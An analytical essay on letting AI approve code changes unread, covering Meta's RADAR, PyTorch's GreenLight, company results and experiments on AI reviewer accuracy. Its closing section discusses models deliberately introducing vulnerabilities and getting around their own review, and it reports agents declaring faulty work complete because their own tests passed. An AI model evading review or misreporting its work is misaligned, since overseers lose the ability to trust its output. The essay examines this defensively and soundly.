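| What Meta vets in advance | The codemod | The codemod's configuration | The runbook and its 60-day record | The author's role, experience and on-call duties |
| Daily cap | None | None | 10 to 2,000 diffs | None |
| Usual risk threshold | None | Safest 20% | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Safest 5% |
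| AI review of each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a diff that passes | None required | None required | None required | After landing, or none under stricter criteria |

The eligibility rules come next, and they stop RADAR from approving diffs that touch open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code within the scope of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Excluding Sarbanes-Oxley code probably spares Meta from defending an AI's approval to its auditors, but the exclusion works only if someone has labelled the code correctly. In the customer table case, a company might label its accounting system but not the application that owns the `referral_code` column, even though the finance department uses that column to calculate payments.

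Over the past 60 days, each RACER runbook must also have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of landed diffs. Meta will block a runbook whose diffs people keep reverting, even if it allows another runbook to make identical edits. It also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

The minimum number of diffs matters because a short clean record proves little. If something hasn't failed in *n* independent attempts, a common rule of thumb is that its failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A runbook with 300 landed diffs and no incidents could therefore still cause an incident in about 1% of its diffs. The record is also a poor guide to the runbook's next diffs if Meta has since changed the model that runs it.

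Daily caps limit how much damage a runbook can do before anyone notices. If 1% of diffs cause incidents, a runbook capped at 10 diffs a day would cause about one incident every ten days, while one capped at 2,000 could cause 20 in a day. Meta gives the highest caps to runbooks with established safety records.

The Diff Risk Score is a machine learning model's prediction of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses thresholds as percentiles, so "P20" lets through the 20% of diffs with the lowest predicted risk. Each organisation within Meta can set its own threshold, and one effectively skips the score for automated diffs and relies on the AI reviewer. Because percentiles are relative, if agents start writing riskier code, the safest half of diffs will include some that would previously have fallen in the riskier half, unless Meta keeps comparing new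 diffs with an older set.

An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. The safe categories include removing dead code, fixing formatting, adding tests, and refactoring that doesn't change the code's behaviour. Human reviewers say they are reluctant to accept such refactoring from an AI without an explanation. Any warning sign, such as a logic error, security hole, performance risk or large structural change, sends the diff to a person. The AI reviewer approves a diff only if every edit belongs to a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

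If the diff also passes the automated checks, it lands after a delay in which a person can still reject it. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay lasts or how often anyone objects. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day. Most diffs probably land without anyone looking at them, since spending one minute on each would take 52 people a full working day.

The removal of `referral_code` could pass most of these filters. It would be short, look like dead code removal and pass its tests. The runbook might have removed hundreds of other unused columns without trouble. The risk score might flag it if earlier database migrations had caused incidents. Otherwise only the delay could stop it, and the finance department would have no reason to be watching during that time.

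### Deferred review

When a person writes the diff, RADAR offers deferred review. If the diff passes the checks, the author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it later. Most engineers and data scientists qualify, as does anyone who has committed more than ten diffs in the past year, provided they are linked to an on-call rotation. Interns have to wait 60 days. RADAR also tests these diffs against stricter criteria, and those that meet them need no human review. Authors can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

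Deferred review removes the wait, but people still have to read the changes, so a team that receives more than it can review still falls behind. Overdue reviews are also easier to ignore when nobody is waiting for them. Adams and colleagues don't report how many deferred reviews people completed or what they found, so the reviews could be anything from careful checks to a formality.

A late review can still lead to a repair, and a colleague learns from it that the code has changed. Adams and colleagues think the current trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is favourable, because the diffs that RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect that this may change as RADAR covers more of the code. Deferred review doesn't satisfy a company policy that requires a second person's approval before release.

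### What Meta's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Meta was evidently choosing diffs that rarely cause trouble. But these ratios don't prove that RADAR's review prevented any incidents, because diffs with a low predicted risk would have caused fewer anyway.

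In the paper's illustration, flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of a company's 10,000 diffs would cause an incident, flagging the riskiest 1,000 might catch 60 of them.

| | Diffs | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

Before any review, the flagged diffs have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest. A company could land the other 9,000 unread and report an impressive safety ratio, even though those 9,000 included 40 of the 100 harmful diffs.

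RADAR's ratio is larger, but its selection is also stricter, because a diff must pass the eligibility rules and the AI reviewer as well as the score. An accurate enough score could produce a ratio close to 50 on its own. For example, if the riskier half of all diffs caused 98% of incidents, its incident rate would be 49 times that of the safer half. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

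They may also make RADAR look safer than it is by calculating its rates from all the diffs it reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't land. People may have landed some of those later, but a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. If only the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed were ever released, and the comparison group contained only released diffs, RADAR's revert rate would be just over half that of other diffs instead of a third. Its incident rate would still be very low, at about a thirty-first of theirs instead of a fiftieth.

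To justify skipping human review, Meta needs to show that people would have caught few of the faults that RADAR let through, not that RADAR catches faults. The paper's evidence on this is a footnote in which Adams and colleagues report that domain experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". They presumably mean that a human reviewer *would not have* detected the incidents. Read literally, the quote means only that no human reviewer did, which is unsurprising if no human reviewed the diffs.

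That judgement deserves some weight, because hindsight usually makes a fault easier to see, and these experts still thought reviewers would have missed it. But the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or the experts' criteria. It also leaves out damage that never became an official incident, such as a wrong figure in a monthly report.

Meta could learn more by having people review a random sample of RADAR-approved diffs before they land. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of them and found three serious faults. At that rate, the 331,720 landed diffs would contain about 500 such faults. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 55,000 hours, or 110 hours per fault found. Meta might reasonably decide to spend those hours on riskier code, and it would know roughly how many serious faults it would miss by doing so.

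The paper's evidence on loosening the rules is weaker. Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that approvals rose while safety stayed the same. But it gives the approval rate only after the change (60.31%), and it gives the revert and incident ratios only for the whole set of diffs, so readers can't compare safety before and after.

The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, in which case RADAR's time was about 77% shorter. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is possible, but simple diffs would probably have moved faster than difficult ones under any system.

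### The Claude Code team's stages

Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts changes by risk in product development as well as routine maintenance. In the process Wang describes, checking starts before there is a pull request. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code), and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation.

After the pull request opens, the required automated checks run on several platforms. Some agents search for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

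A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, but changes to some parts of the code always need approval from at least one. After approval, the change enters a merge queue, which applies it to the latest version of the main branch and runs the checks again. This catches changes that work separately but fail together.

The team tries to minimise human review time without raising the revert or incident rate. For each pull request, it tracks the number of human approvals and comments and how long the work waits for a person. Limiting reverts and incidents makes sense because repairing a bad change can take up the time saved on review.

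The share of the team's merges that were reverted fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, but merges more than doubled, so the number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if 50 of 1,000 merges were reverted in the first month and 60 of 2,000 in the last, the reverted share would have fallen by 40%, but the team would have had ten more reverts.

The team had no control group of comparable changes that went through the old process. Anthropic's models improved over the same months, and better code needs fewer reverts whoever reviews it. The team can also deal with a fault by releasing a repair or switching off the faulty feature, and neither would count as a revert. If engineers came to prefer these methods, the reverted share would fall even if the code had just as many faults.

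Wang argues that each layer of checking catches some faults and misses others, so few faults get through every layer. If six layers each independently missed half of all faults, only one fault in 64 would get through. But layers that work from the same repository can all miss the same faults. If one fault in ten depended on something outside the repository, as the finance report does, at least one in ten would get through however many such layers the team added.

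The classifier that sets how many people must approve a change can also be wrong. Daine Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*, argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. Under this rule, a risky change misclassified as safe still gets its usual reviewer. But most companies want a classifier to reduce the total amount of reading, and this rule can't do that.

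Mawer also criticises the permissive starter policy for Anthropic's Claude Approvals because it doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. An edit to such a file may look like a harmless documentation change but can affect every later change those agents write. A company that lets a classifier remove reviewers should at least require a person to review changes to these files and to the policy that controls the classifier.

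### GreenLight and other versions

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, has adapted RADAR. In a playbook published in May, PyTorch (2026) planned to limit automatic approvals to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files being changed. Its stated aim was to remove friction from changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. By November the project had a working system called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

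Restricting approval to trusted authors makes sense for a project that accepts code from strangers. But it relies on the maintainer understanding the change, and a maintainer who merges an agent's work without reading it adds little to the approval except their name. GreenLight also applies the method to open-source code, which Meta's rules for RADAR exclude. If a release of an open-source library contains a fault, its maintainers can publish a corrected version, but they can't make other companies install it.

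The playbook also proposed sorting code by the repository it is kept in. In May, PyTorch did not accept unreviewed AI-written code in its main repository. Experiments with such code went into separate repositories, where a person was still responsible for the design. The code had to sit behind an interface designed by a person, so that the team could replace the code without affecting anything else. This makes some faults less harmful and easier to fix, without anyone having to predict which changes contain them.

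Other companies have reported faster merging after letting AI approve some changes. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe a repository at the web hosting company Vercel that receives over 400 pull requests a week. The average time to merge there fell from 29 hours to 10.9. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that a risk-assessment bot helped the language-learning company Duolingo cut merge times from 18 hours to 12 without increasing defects.

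Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that merge times at the marketing software company Customer.io fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, with no production incidents in 500 AI-approved pull requests. By the 3/*n* rule, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a company that merged 400 such changes a week could expect two or three incidents a week. The 500 changes were presumably also among the safer ones, so the result can't justify letting AI approve riskier work.

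Greptile, an AI reviewer, can approve a change automatically only after giving it a perfect score, and only if the change's risk level is no higher than the maximum the customer has set. Its documentation, *Auto-approve PRs*, recommends the feature only for low-risk changes.

Honeycomb has so far chosen not to approve any changes automatically, even though it more than doubled its merges on peak days. It first wants safeguards including written rules that an AI reviewer can check, fast tests, monitoring that traces production problems to the pull requests that caused them, and a way to keep people informed about changes they no longer approve. It warns that a company could automatically approve every change under 20 lines and report the same approval rate as a company with all of these safeguards.

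Honeycomb also passes on figures from Intercom, a customer service software company that approved 19.2% of its pull requests automatically in April 2026. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb points out that people's revert rate can rise because AI takes over the easy changes and leaves them the hard ones. Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. That split between easy and hard changes is a less likely explanation for the fall in downtime, because the measure covers all of Intercom's changes. The fall could still have come from better testing or quicker recovery.

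Early results can also reverse. In the first quarter of 2026, Honeycomb had 1.7 times as many incidents as in an average quarter of 2024, but about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before, so each change seemed to have become safer. In the second quarter, incidents rose to 2.9 times the 2024 average, although the number of pull requests hardly grew. A company that had loosened its rules after the first quarter would have relied on a trend that lasted three months. The same could happen at the company Imprint, where incidents fell 42% from one half-year to the next while merges per engineer reached four times their level of two years earlier, according to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026).

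### Predicting which changes will take the most work

Some routing tools predict how much work a change will cause its reviewers, which is easier to measure than harm. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 GitHub repositories. The model uses only information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of lines and files, the file types, and whether the description contains a plan. When it flagged a fifth of pull requests, it caught 69% of the high-effort ones, defined as the 20% with the most reviews and comments.

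The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high-effort pull request above a random easier one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.96 on later pull requests, but about 0.83 on repositories it hadn't seen in training. A simpler model that used only the size of the change fell from 0.93 to 0.65. A company that buys such a tool should test it on its own repositories before relying on the advertised accuracy.

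A project could use these predictions to schedule reviewers' time, or to ask for a plan before anyone reads a sprawling change. They are much less suited to deciding which changes are safe to merge unread. The diff that changes `days > 30` to `days >= 30` would take almost no effort to review, but it could make a shop refuse returns that its policy allows.

The way the researchers measured effort makes this problem worse. In their data, 28.3% of pull requests merged in under a minute, usually too quickly for anyone to have read them. These changes got few comments, so they counted as low-effort. A model trained on such records partly learns which changes people have tended to skip. If a company uses the model to decide what people may skip, it makes that habit a policy without checking whether the habit was safe.

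The Diff Risk Score avoids this problem because Meta trains it mainly to predict incidents. But it also depends on what people noticed. If nobody connects a wrong payment to the migration that caused it, the records show that migration as safe, and similar migrations may later get lower scores.

### Staged release and rollback

Companies that let changes merge unread rely on staged release to limit the damage from faults. The new version goes to a few users or servers first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The Claude Code team puts new work behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without another release. Anthropic's employees use the new work first, followed by users on the "latest" channel and later those on the "stable" one. If something breaks, the author or the engineer on call can turn off the flag, revert the change or release a fix.

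Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through the new version on the first day. A fault that spoils one order in 100 would spoil about ten orders that day instead of 1,000, and someone would probably notice. But a fault that spoils one order in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of spoiling none of the first 1,000. If it spoils none, the shop would release the new version to everyone, and the fault would then spoil about ten orders a day.

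Honeycomb says this kind of containment is why AI has not caused a spectacular failure there. It separates components so that one can fail without bringing down the others, uses feature flags, and gives people and agents only the access they need. But it reports that its 53 incidents in the second quarter of 2026 put real strain on the teams that handled them, so even small incidents can exhaust a team if there are enough of them.

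High volume also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. If a company merges 500 changes a day and keeps each day's changes in the first stage for a day, an error there has 500 possible sources. Separate flags help because engineers can turn features off one at a time, but a change to shared code may not have a flag.

Rollback works best when the damage stops as soon as the old code is restored. It can't bring back deleted data, such as the contents of the customer column, and a backup holds that data only as it was at the time of the backup. If the new version has been saving data in a different format, the old version may not be able to read it.

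A rollback also can't undo a leak. If an agent adds a password to a public repository, a revert removes it from the current version but not from the history, and anyone who copied it still has it. The company has to replace the password and check whether anyone used it. If the agent leaks customers' medical records, the company can't replace them with new ones as it can a password.

Slow damage can go unnoticed through every stage of the release. The finance report runs once a month, so a five-day rollout could finish with flat error graphs weeks before anyone opened the report. A security hole may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it. By then, hundreds of later changes may depend on the faulty one, and removing it could break them.

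A risk score that predicts only the chance of an incident can rank changes badly. Suppose one change has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs $500 and that a rollback ends in minutes, and another has a 0.1% chance of destroying data worth $1 million. The average loss is $25 for the first and $1,000 for the second, but under this score a person would review the first and the second would go through without review. Companies should therefore require a person to review any change they can't undo, however low its score.

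Engineers can often make the dangerous step reversible for a while. Before dropping `referral_code`, the company could block all access to the column and keep the data for more than a month. The finance report would fail on its next run, and an engineer could restore access in minutes.

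## How well AI reviewers judge changes written by AI

When a company lets changes merge without a person reading them, an AI reviewer is often the last to examine the code. The simplest AI reviewer is a model that is given the diff and told to look for faults. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 made many useful comments this way but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole repository and run code.

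### From diff to verdict

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault, such as logic errors or security holes. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against the code's actual behavior and discards false positives. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. The label "important" marks a bug to fix before merging, "nit" a minor issue, and "pre-existing" a bug that was there before the change.

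Teams can adjust the reviewer with a file of instructions, for example by requiring it to cite a specific line for any claim about what the code does. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing 400 pull requests a week would cost roughly $8,000.

These comments don't approve or block anything by default. A team that wants to block merges can set its own automated checks to stop any merge with important findings. It also has to decide what happens when a review crashes or times out, because an unfinished review posts no findings, just like a review that found no problems. Approval needs a further rule, such as the one in Meta's RADAR, which requires every edit to belong to a safe category and the AI reviewer to be sufficiently confident.

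### False alarms and missed faults

A false alarm is a reported fault that isn't real, or the rejection of a correct change. A missed fault is a real one that the reviewer doesn't report. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the reviewer report only what it is most sure of, but it then misses more. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 faults:

| | Reports only near-certain faults | Reports anything suspicious |
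|---|---|---|
| Findings posted | 50 | 200 |
| Real faults found | 45 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 120 |
| Faults missed | 55 | 20 |

OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of posting a finding as

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm),

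where *P* is the probability that the finding is correct. If a real finding saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes and a false alarm costs another ten, a finding is worth posting when *P* is above about 29%. In the table, the more suspicious reviewer posts 150 extra findings, of which 35, or 23%, are real. On average, those aren't worth a developer's time. But if each missed fault costs eight hours of repairs, the threshold falls to about 4%, and the extra findings are well worth posting.

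How strict an AI reviewer should be therefore depends on who else will review the change. If a colleague also reviews it, they may catch faults the AI reviewer misses. If the AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge, a missed fault goes straight to release. A company that starts letting its AI reviewer approve changes, rather than only comment on them, should therefore make it stricter.

### Ninety patches that passed their tests

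*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers can catch faults that ordinary tests miss. It used 90 patches that agents had written for reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to a stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels.

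Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the issue's text and the repository, and could write and run their own tests, but had no web access.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted, low effort | 37 of 55 (67%) | 36 (65%) | 43 (78%) |
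| Wrong patches accepted, medium effort | 26 (47%) | 33 (60%) | 35 (64%) |
| Wrong patches accepted, high effort | 25 (45%) | 27 (49%) | 28 (51%) |
| Correct patches rejected at low, medium, high effort | 2, 2, 2 of 35 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 7, 4 |
| Average cost of a review at high effort | 12 cents | 4.7 cents | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped, though Opus, the strongest of the three models, barely improved beyond medium effort. At high effort, all three accepted about the same number of wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones, or about 167 in every 1,000. Of those 167 wrong patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 91 and accept 76. It would also reject about 48 of the good patches.

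The true miss rate may be lower, because the stricter tests come from Django's official fixes and can demand more than the issue asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the tested behaviour. Opus at high effort still accepted eight of the remaining 23, over a third, though the sample is too small to show that more effort helps. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback described the defect, so a team that reads only the verdict would miss it.

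AI also did much of the research. According to the paper's disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, calculated the statistics, drew the figures and drafted the text. Claude models also sorted the reviews by whether they had named the defect, and no person checked the sorting. AI agents labelled the patches using written rules, the three authors each checked 30 patches, and Shen decided on the proposed label changes. Eleven labels changed after the reviews had run, but the main statistical tests lead to the same conclusions with the original labels. The error rates are therefore the most reliable results. The figure of 32 disputed patches is much less reliable, because it depends on a model's unchecked judgement about patches that it had also reviewed. Shen develops an agent tool with a review gate of this kind, but the results do little to promote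 such gates.

These reviews cost at most 12 cents on average, less than a hundredth of the price of Anthropic's multi-agent product. Larger pull requests explain some of that difference, but a system with several passes and a verification step might also review code better.

In a larger experiment, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had each of ten models, from four developers, judge 2,180 finished pieces of work by coding agents, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Opus 5.5 was among the lenient reviewers, although at high effort it had rejected more than half of the wrong Django patches. A company therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from one set of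 code will apply to its own code.

### What records from real projects add

In ordinary use nobody knows how many faults a reviewer missed, so companies tend to report how developers respond to its comments. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but give no figures. A code change in response to a comment suggests that the comment was useful, but doesn't prove that the fault was real, especially if an agent is making the changes. Response rates also don't cover the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comments.

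Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 GitHub pull requests with review comments from the AIDev dataset. Of the pull requests that had no formal approval or rejection, projects merged 45% of the 281 with comments only from review agents and 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. The researchers attribute part of the gap to noise in the agents' comments. In 60% of the pull requests with only agent comments that projects closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments dealt with a significant problem, which the researchers identified mainly by keywords.

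This doesn't show that poor comments caused the closures, because the researchers didn't measure noise in the agent-only pull requests that were merged. Maintainers may also have left a pull request to the review agents because they had no interest in it. The study didn't count the faults the agents caught or missed. Its advice to use review agents for narrow checks, such as particular security problems, is plausible but needs a test that counts faults.

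### When the same model writes and reviews

An AI review adds little if it misses the same faults as the step before it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when the writer and the reviewer come from the same model family, because they share training data and methods. Without an outside specification, the reviewer can check only whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what somebody wanted.

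In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They accepted 21 of the same wrong patches, and the overlap would have been about 13 if their misses had been unrelated. Some of that overlap probably comes from patches that are hard for any reviewer to judge, or whose labels are doubtful.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. In its tests, the reviewer found known bugs more often in human-written code than in Codex's code. This could be because the model has the same blind spots when writing and reviewing, or because the bugs in Codex's code were subtler.

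**Reviewing in a fresh session** removes the conversation in which the model wrote the code. This may help, because in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated a patch as more correct when it was presented as their own than when it was attributed to another model. But a fresh session can't remove a preference for documentation. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that this largely explains why models seem to prefer their own code when they don't know who wrote it. Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's about 64% of the time.

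Having a model review its own work in a fresh session has a small measured benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of a model's code, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a score that combines false alarms and misses, the model did slightly better in a fresh session (28.6%) than in the original one (27.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little extra effort.

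**A different model** may find different faults. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also acknowledges that the records for the original model can't be checked against its raw output, and that the program matching findings to errors may have treated the two models differently.

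The pairing of author and reviewer models also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted a final version.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
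| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three wrong solutions and broke 13 correct ones. Claude's reviews greatly improved Codex's work, but the pair still did slightly worse than Claude alone and cost about twice as much. For these tasks, a company would have done better to let Claude, the stronger model, write the code. The harm from Codex's reviews also depended on letting it rewrite the solutions. If it could only comment, Claude could have rejected the bad advice.

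**A test against outside facts** gives the reviewer information that no model could get by rereading the code. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous ones. Working alone, the agents finished an average of 51% of chains correctly. They often declared faulty work complete because their own tests had passed, and later requests built on the mistake. Telling the agent when a request had failed verification, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the average to 59%. Starting a new session on the same code without that message did not help.

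More specific feedback worked better. Telling the agent once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as telling it three times only that it was wrong. But this feedback came from hidden tests that already contained the right answers. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a correct verdict is, but most companies still have to find a way to produce one. Repairs also raised the share of chains in which working features broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

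In the customer table case, a fresh session and a different model would both have searched the same repository and found no use of the column. Either would have found the finance report if it had checked the database's query log.

### Should human review remain mandatory?

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review more cheaply than people. Agents can look for defects and security holes in every change without tiring, enforce a team's standards, and explain any part of the code on request. Monperrus also considers mandatory human review of agents' code unstable, both because it causes delays and because people can't find subtle errors in plausible code just by reading it, so their approvals become a formality. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new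 architecture and regulated code.

Kamalı and colleagues would keep a person in every review. In their design, agents draft the description, compare the change with the issue it is supposed to solve, run it in a sandbox and trace which other parts of the program depend on it. The change's author has to confirm the description before the pull request opens. A human reviewer can then question the agents about their findings before making the final decision. Both papers propose how review should work, and neither reports a trial.

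Monperrus's claim about finding faults goes beyond the evidence. He lists a comparison of agents and people on changes with known defects as future research, and concedes that until then any claim of superiority must "rest on proxy evidence". The experiments with AI reviewers don't show whether agents or people find more faults either, because nobody gave the same patches to human reviewers, who might have missed more. Monperrus would run several agents, possibly based on different models, and require them to agree, in order to catch faults that a single agent misses. But requiring both Opus and Haiku to approve would still have let through 21 of the 55 wrong Django patches. Requiring human approval isn't a reliable remedy either. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

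Monperrus would replace code review as a source of shared understanding with explanations written by agents, supplemented by pair programming and design discussions. These could teach people more than a hurried review does. But a busy engineer can easily skip an optional explanation, while a required review at least puts the change in front of a second person. If that person approves without reading, the advantage disappears, and the team has neither a review nor a design discussion.

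Accountability is harder to hand over to an AI reviewer. Monperrus points out that automated tests already block releases without a named person making each decision, and that an agent's logs can record more than informal comments do. But an AI reviewer makes a new judgement about each change, whereas an engineer decides in advance what a test will check. Monperrus accepts that more work is needed on who is responsible when an agent approves something harmful. Human approval attaches a person's name to each change, although the 71 merges at Bashi AI show that the named person may not have made the decision. A company that lets AI approve changes could make someone responsible for the reviewer's rules and its measured error rate, and still require a named person to approve anything that can't be undone.

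Recent practice only partly supports the prediction that mandatory review will collapse. Agarwal and colleagues found that open-source projects added human review as agents became more common. But other research they cite suggests that individual reviewers became less demanding, which is a step towards review becoming the formality that Monperrus expects.

### Review as a safeguard against harmful models

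OpenAI presents automated code review as a defence against its own models as well as against ordinary mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that AI-written code may introduce severe vulnerabilities, "whether accidentally or intentionally", and that nobody can assume the systems writing it are trustworthy. They describe review, which checks a model's output, as only one layer of defence, to use alongside monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, tests of its behaviour and other safety work. They call over-reliance on review a serious risk.

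The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so OpenAI watches for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in pull requests from Codex and from people, and conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. This comparison might reveal a sudden collapse in the reviewer's performance, but it is much less informative about rare, deliberate harm, because a few missed cases would hardly change the averages. The averages would also shift if Codex began to write better code.

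Most accuracy figures for AI reviewers are based on unintentional mistakes and may not apply to code that a model has deliberately made harmful. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment on security patches designed to deceive, in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time on average. A developer that counts code review among its safeguards should therefore measure and report how often its reviewer detects deliberately harmful changes, separately from its performance on ordinary bugs.
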